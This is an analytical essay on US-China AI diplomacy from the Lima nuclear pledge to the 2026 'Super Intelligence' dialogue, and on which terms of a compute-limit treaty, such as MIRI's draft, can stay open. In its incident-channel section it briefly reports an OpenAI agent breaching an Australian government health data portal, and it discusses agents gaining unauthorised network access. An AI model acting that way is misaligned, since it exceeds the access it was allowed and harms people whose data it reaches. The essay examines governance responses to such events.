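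The Lima promise therefore probably doesn't cover AI in early warning, targeting and advice, as long as a person still gives the order. The best argument against this reading is that "human control" means little if the person giving the order has no time to question the machine. Neither government has publicly settled the question.

Neither side gave up much by making the statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was not prompted by a fear that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him calling human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. He also said the two countries had never said this together before, according to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

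Little followed for the next eighteen months. The two governments had held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel did not survive the change of American president. Before the new talks in 2026, the Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

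Nobody has publicly accused either country of breaking the promise, but this isn't evidence that the wording is effective. The promise is not legally binding, neither government seems to have wanted to do what it rules out, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to see where the software's role ends.

### One dialogue with two names

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI, and made the plans more definite in Washington that September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The two countries would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for "SI incidents". China's foreign ministry announced the same plans but called the talks the "China-U.S.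 AI Dialogue".

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term. The Chinese ministry did not confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

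The word "respects" lets China note the American term without adopting it, much as "acknowledges" let the United States note China's position on Taiwan in 1979. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term, and Chinese officials could keep using their own. The difference has done no visible harm because so far it concerns only a title.

The wording would matter more if it decided which events the governments must report. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the agreed term was for "applicable technologies". If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced systems, Beijing might classify an accident with a weaker program as an AI incident while Washington would not classify it as an SI incident. This problem disappears if the term is Trump's word for AI in general. The White House has used it that way, but it would be safer for the two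 governments to put that meaning in writing.

The word "incident" is more likely to cause trouble. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different criteria. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

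The same VOA article mentions an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's test immediately, but Chan's only if it had done serious harm. A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor events, but a high one would let a government wait to give warning until the damage was done. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

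### What the November exchange produced

The channel was apparently still unfinished in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were "establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. This may have been the promised exchange, depending on what the White House had meant in September. The Korea Times thought the fact sheet probably referred to this meeting, in which case the governments kept to their timetable. If they had promised a separate session of officials, there was no clear public sign by late November that it had happened.

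Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

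The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presented this as Xi's proposal and did not mention military decisions.

Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement but is much vaguer. The term "nuclear weapon" is well understood, but "major" has no clear boundary and "involved" may require less than control. For example, an officer who switches on a group of drones in the morning is involved in what they do that afternoon. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

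The wording let the presidents report progress on AI during a bitter dispute over chips. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

There is no compliance dispute over the dialogue or the Shenzhen understanding either. The governments have promised to talk and to set up a channel, but have published neither a duty to report particular incidents nor a common text on military AI. If an autonomous Chinese drone sank one Philippine patrol boat, Washington could cite "any military decisions". Beijing could reply that sinking one small boat was not a "major" action, or that those were Bessent's words and China had never published them.

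## Which terms of an AI risk agreement could stay open

The United States and China have made so few commitments to each other about AI that neither could easily break one. A treaty limiting how companies train AI models would contain commitments that are easier to break. In training, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, often for months. In a hypothetical treaty of this kind, governments A and B create a small technical staff and a council in which each has a veto. Their negotiators can't define every term before signing, so they must choose which to leave open.

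No government has signed such a treaty, so any judgement about which wording would work best has to be inferred from older disputes, such as those over missiles and uranium enrichment.

### Six questions about a term

1. Does a duty depend on the term, or does the term only state a purpose? Washington and Beijing can call their AI talks by different names because neither name changes what anyone has to do.
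2. Must an inspector get a yes or a no from it? Inspectors in Iran could check a limit of 5,060 centrifuges, but they could not have checked a limit of "few".
3. How soon will a real case force the parties to choose? Moscow was already developing the disputed missile when the 1972 agreement left "heavy" undefined.
4. Can anyone undo the harm if a government acts on the wrong reading? Israel could make up a late delivery of water to Jordan, but nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq.
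5. Is there a body that can close the term? An American and Soviet commission eventually defined "tested in an ABM mode".
6. Is the deal still worth having if the other side's reading prevails? The United States lost the argument about heavy missiles, but the agreement still stopped Moscow from building more silos for its largest ones.

These questions should not carry equal weight. If no duty depends on a term, it can stay vague whatever the other answers are. If an inspector needs a yes-or-no answer, or if a mistake would be permanent, the parties should define the term before they sign. Other terms can stay open if the first hard case is far off or a body can settle their meaning in time. But a government should not sign open wording if it would regret the treaty under its rival's reading, because the treaty's value to it would then depend on winning a later dispute.

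### Seven terms in an AI treaty

The answers below are inferences, and they assume that the staff and the council work reasonably well.

| Term | Does a duty depend on it? | Must an inspector get a yes or no? | First hard case | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Can the staff or council close it? | Still worthwhile under the rival reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | No | No | Perhaps never | Yes | No need | Yes |
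| Name of the technology | Yes | Sometimes | When a new method appears | Partly | Yes | Yes, while today's methods dominate |
| Covered training run | Yes | Yes | Within months | No, because others can copy a finished model | Only if both governments agree | No |
| Incident to report | Yes | Only afterwards | Within weeks | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for defensive or safety research | Yes | Yes | Within months | No | Yes, if it decides before training starts | No |
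| Inspectors' access | Yes | Yes, at the door | The first inspection | Partly, since evidence may vanish | Too slowly | No |
| Duty to consult | Yes | No | The first complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The next table gives the rival readings and the wording that these answers favour.

| Term | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Likely dispute | Best wording (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: to reduce "severe risk" | Mass deaths or loss of control over AI | Also unemployment and propaganda | What to put on the agenda | Vague |
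| Technology: "advanced AI" | Today's large language models | Any system that can do a broad range of mental work | Whether a model built by a new method escapes the treaty | General, with listed exceptions |
| Covered training run | The main run only | All training that contributes to the finished model | Whether two runs below the limit are really one run above it | Precise |
| Incident to report | Serious physical or economic harm | Any unauthorised act by an AI system in the other country | Whether a government should have reported a harmless break-in | General, with a few precise triggers |
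| Exemption for "defensive or safety research" | Tests on existing models | Any training with a protective purpose | Whether a company may build a dangerous model in order to study it | Precise |
| Inspectors' "access" | Entry to the building | Also code, data and chip records | Whether a locked server room is a breach | Precise |
| Duty to "consult" | A written reply | A meeting, with evidence | Whether an empty reply is enough | General on the subject, precise on deadlines |

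A detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how drafters might handle most of these terms. MIRI, an American organisation, thinks that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. Those two governments would at first make up the treaty's council, which could act only by consensus.

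The draft defines AI broadly, as a computer system that does tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers, which nobody wants to regulate. But they fear that a treaty covering only machine learning, the current method, would encourage researchers to look for others. Canfil's experiment gives them some support, since lawyers applied the less precise text more readily to an unforeseen satellite.

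The draft's definition of superintelligence is harder to apply. It covers any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector has to check only whether the training run had permission and how large it was. This is a good way to keep a general term in a treaty without making enforcement depend on it.

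The draft treats exemptions similarly. Its technical staff could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they considered safe, though either council member could veto the decision. The parties might disagree about what counts as a "safety evaluation", but they would argue about it before the training took place. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, does not specify who decides whether its national security exclusion applies.

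The precise deadline for access would do little to constrain China or the United States. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had approved the inspection, and either country could block an inspection of its own sites by voting against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it.

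The draft's consultation terms give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify, compared with ten days for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft does not define what counts as a sufficient clarification, but this probably matters little, because a government that gets an empty answer can take its complaint to the council.

The draft has no general duty to report accidents. A government must report a training run above the limits if it discovers one, and must pass on any restricted research results its scientists find by chance. Neither duty would apply if an AI system broke into another country's health database. A reporting clause could begin with a broad duty and a short list of clear cases, such as any entry into a foreign government's network. Governments could add to the list as they gained experience, since most mistakes would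 lead only to a late or unnecessary report.

The riskiest open wording in the MIRI draft allows a state to take "Protective Actions", including military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Nobody else has to assess the evidence first, and Resolution 1441 on Iraq had much the same gap. The council would review the action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

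Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit threat deters cheating better than an implied one. Both are reasons to mention force in the treaty, but neither justifies making the attacker the only judge of the evidence, when a mistaken strike could start a war.

### A limit that loosens by itself

The size of a training run is easier to define than danger because developers can count the arithmetic operations. Suppose A and B ban runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that companies' largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶, more than ten times this limit. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10²⁴.

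Even a count of operations needs careful definitions. Some chips save time by using less precise arithmetic, so the MIRI draft counts either the total operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also sets a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before the treaty, but it does not specify whether several rounds of further training on the same model count together. Ten rounds of 9 × 10²² operations would each fall under the limit but add up to nine times as much. Inspectors would have to approve each round, which reduces the danger, but a clear rule on adding rounds up would be safer.

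The larger problem is that developers keep finding better methods and better data, so they need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at signing will take

10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. With threefold gains, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Seen the other way round, a run at the legal limit after two years will achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the parties signed.

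Nobody knows the true rate. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but for the cost of running models, not training them. Other recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates gains of 16 to 60 times a year from recent models, though its author expects only about 20 times for the following year.

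| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations for the same capability after one year | After two years | Time until a run at the limit matches a 10²⁶ run at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3× (2024 study) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 20× (MIRI author's expectation) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 months |
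| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish how much computing they used and tests of capability soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions in computing of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, and describes its method as quite unreliable.

A single rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading because, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the improvement appears only in large runs. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, unmonitored. Such a cluster can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, that would be enough after three years to produce a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at signing. If small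 runs gain much less from new methods, reaching that point would take longer.

### Three ways to write the limit

Two years after signing, a company in B plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency has tripled each year, the model will be about as capable as one that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at signing, and the treaty would have banned that larger run.

| Wording | Can an inspector apply it before training? | Is B's run legal? | What A and B argue about |
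|---|---|---|---|
| "No run shall exceed 10²⁵ operations." | Yes | Yes | Whether the treaty still does its job |
| "No party shall train an unacceptably dangerous model." | No | Nobody can tell | How dangerous the model is, and who decides |
| "No run shall exceed the limit in the annex, which the council shall revise to prevent models more capable than a 10²⁵ run could produce at signing." | Yes | No, if the council has lowered the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁴ | How fast efficiency is improving |

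The fixed number avoids a compliance dispute over B's run only because it permits what the parties meant to stop. It would still slow progress a good deal, though not halt it. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in computing for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, without a limit, runs of 10²⁶ would grow to 2.5 × 10²⁷ within two years, 250 times the treaty's limit.

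By contrast, the ban on "unacceptably dangerous" models does not become outdated, and it covers a model trained by any method. But as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training it. A could make its case only once the model existed and somebody could copy or steal it. The parties might agree on a set of tests to define "dangerous", which would help with later decisions about releasing a model but would not help an inspector decide whether training may begin.

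The revisable annex is probably the best of the three. A and B would argue about the next limit before anyone had broken it, so neither would have to accuse the other of cheating. The technical staff could measure efficiency from the smaller training runs it monitored. The European Union already has a revisable threshold, though in a law and not a treaty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission change the figure.

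The annex works only if the council can agree to lower the limit. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff can change the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government that prefers the looser limit needs only to vote no, and that limit becomes less effective every month as methods improve.

A and B could reverse the default, as the Security Council did in 2015 with sanctions on Iran. The limit would fall to a third of its level each year unless both governments voted to keep it. This idea is inferred from the Iran case and is not in the MIRI draft. The governments would still need to measure efficiency, because the fixed rate could be wrong. After three years the limit would be 3.7 × 10²³, which would be more than three times too strict if efficiency had doubled each year and 37 times too loose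 if it had improved tenfold each year. But a government that wanted to keep the limit unchanged would have to persuade the other one.

The MIRI draft also tries to slow efficiency gains. It restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities" or "dramatically reduce" the computing that models need. Both phrases are vague, and a researcher who speeds up a medical program may not know whether the method would also improve a general one. The draft assigns such questions to a division of the technical staff. This makes the vagueness tolerable, but even the most precise number in the treaty then depends partly on how officials interpret "significantly" and "dramatically".

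### What fast progress does to postponement

Fast technical progress shortens the time two governments have to benefit from a treaty before the argument they postponed comes up again. Suppose an AI treaty is worth 10 a year to government A for ten years, or 100 in all. If A insists on a precise definition, it succeeds with probability 0.4, as in the strait example, so insisting has an expected value of 40.

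Suppose A and B agree to limit training runs to 10²⁵ operations but leave open what to do about any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations at the time of signing. Such a model becomes possible within the limit once efficiency has improved tenfold. Assume that the first one causes a dispute that ends the treaty. If efficiency triples each year, this happens after 2.1 years, so the open text is worth only 21. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the open text is worth 10. It is worth more than 40 only if the dispute is more than four years away, which requires efficiency to improve by less than about 1.8 times a year, slower than even the lowest estimate in the table.

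The result changes if the council can settle what the open term means. If it has a probability *q* of settling the dispute and saving the treaty, the open text with tenfold gains is worth 10 + 90*q*, which is more than 40 when *q* is above one-third. With threefold gains, a probability of about a quarter is enough. The values are invented, but it should be true more widely that the faster the technology moves, the more an open term depends on somebody being able to settle its meaning.

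Fast progress also gives the parties one reason to postpone a decision. Each year brings more evidence about what new models can do, so they may learn in months what once took a decade. This is a good reason to leave a term open for a short, fixed period while technical staff run tests, but a weak one for leaving it to a review conference held every five years, because efficiency would have improved 243-fold by then even if it only tripled each year.

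### Numbers now or a framework first

Proposals for an AI treaty differ on how much the parties should settle before they sign. One approach is to set numerical limits in the treaty, which goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a proposal that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative words. They cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which worked fairly well.

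Supporters of numerical limits disagree on which number to use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, describes one that would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for an international consortium. A third uses no numbers and would ban models that pose an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety measures exist. Scher and colleagues describe their own figures as guesses that need further study. A precise limit can lack a firm basis, but the parties can still tell whether someone has exceeded it.

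Under a framework convention, governments first agree on aims, principles and a place to meet, and settle the details later. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations and cites the framework conventions on climate change and tobacco. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. The proposal puts more weight on including poorer countries than the MIRI draft does, and warns that rules are fragmenting because governments have different priorities and capacities.

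A framework lets many governments join before they agree on a limit, and each then has a say in setting it. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer led to a protocol with binding cuts in two years, but the 1992 climate convention took five years to produce emissions targets. If AI efficiency triples every year, it improves ninefold during a two-year wait. AI may resemble the ozone case more than the climate case in one respect, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, just as only a few made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. However, no government expected those chemicals to bring it a military advantage.

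A framework agreement can omit obligations for specific types of AI, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention gained no obligation aimed specifically at general-purpose models. The most powerful models fall under the same broad risk provisions as every other AI system.

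Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a position between the two approaches. He would begin with a firm limit on computing for a fixed period but leave open the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation, set up at the start, would specify those conditions when the period ended. Finke would leave them open because a condition that everyone can check may not match the real danger. A date, for example, may arrive before anyone has made AI safer. "Sufficient progress in safety research" is closer to what matters, but governments could argue about it indefinitely.

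By the six questions, this term can reasonably stay open. Nobody needs it on the day of signing, inspectors never have to apply it, and a body exists to settle it. The danger is that the body may fail to agree. If the limit then lapses, a government that wants to resume training can get its way by blocking agreement, and if the limit continues, so can a government that prefers the ban. The parties should therefore decide before they sign whether the limit lapses or continues without agreement, even if they leave the conditions for later.

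Finke also keeps a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The MIRI draft has a similar clause for "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests, in language taken from older arms treaties. Defining such events would probably achieve little, because a state that feels seriously threatened will leave anyway. The notice period matters more, because it determines how long the other members have to react. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

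The hardest question in choosing between the two approaches may be who gets to revise the details. In the MIRI draft, two governments can change the limits for every member, which allows quick revision but gives the others little reason to feel bound by the result. A system centred on the United Nations would probably give many more governments a say, but if it worked by consensus, any of them could block a change to an outdated limit. One compromise would let the few states that can train the largest models revise the limits quickly, while all members vote on the exemptions and on the purpose of the limits. Governments outside the small group might still refuse to join, but they would know before signing which decisions they were giving up.
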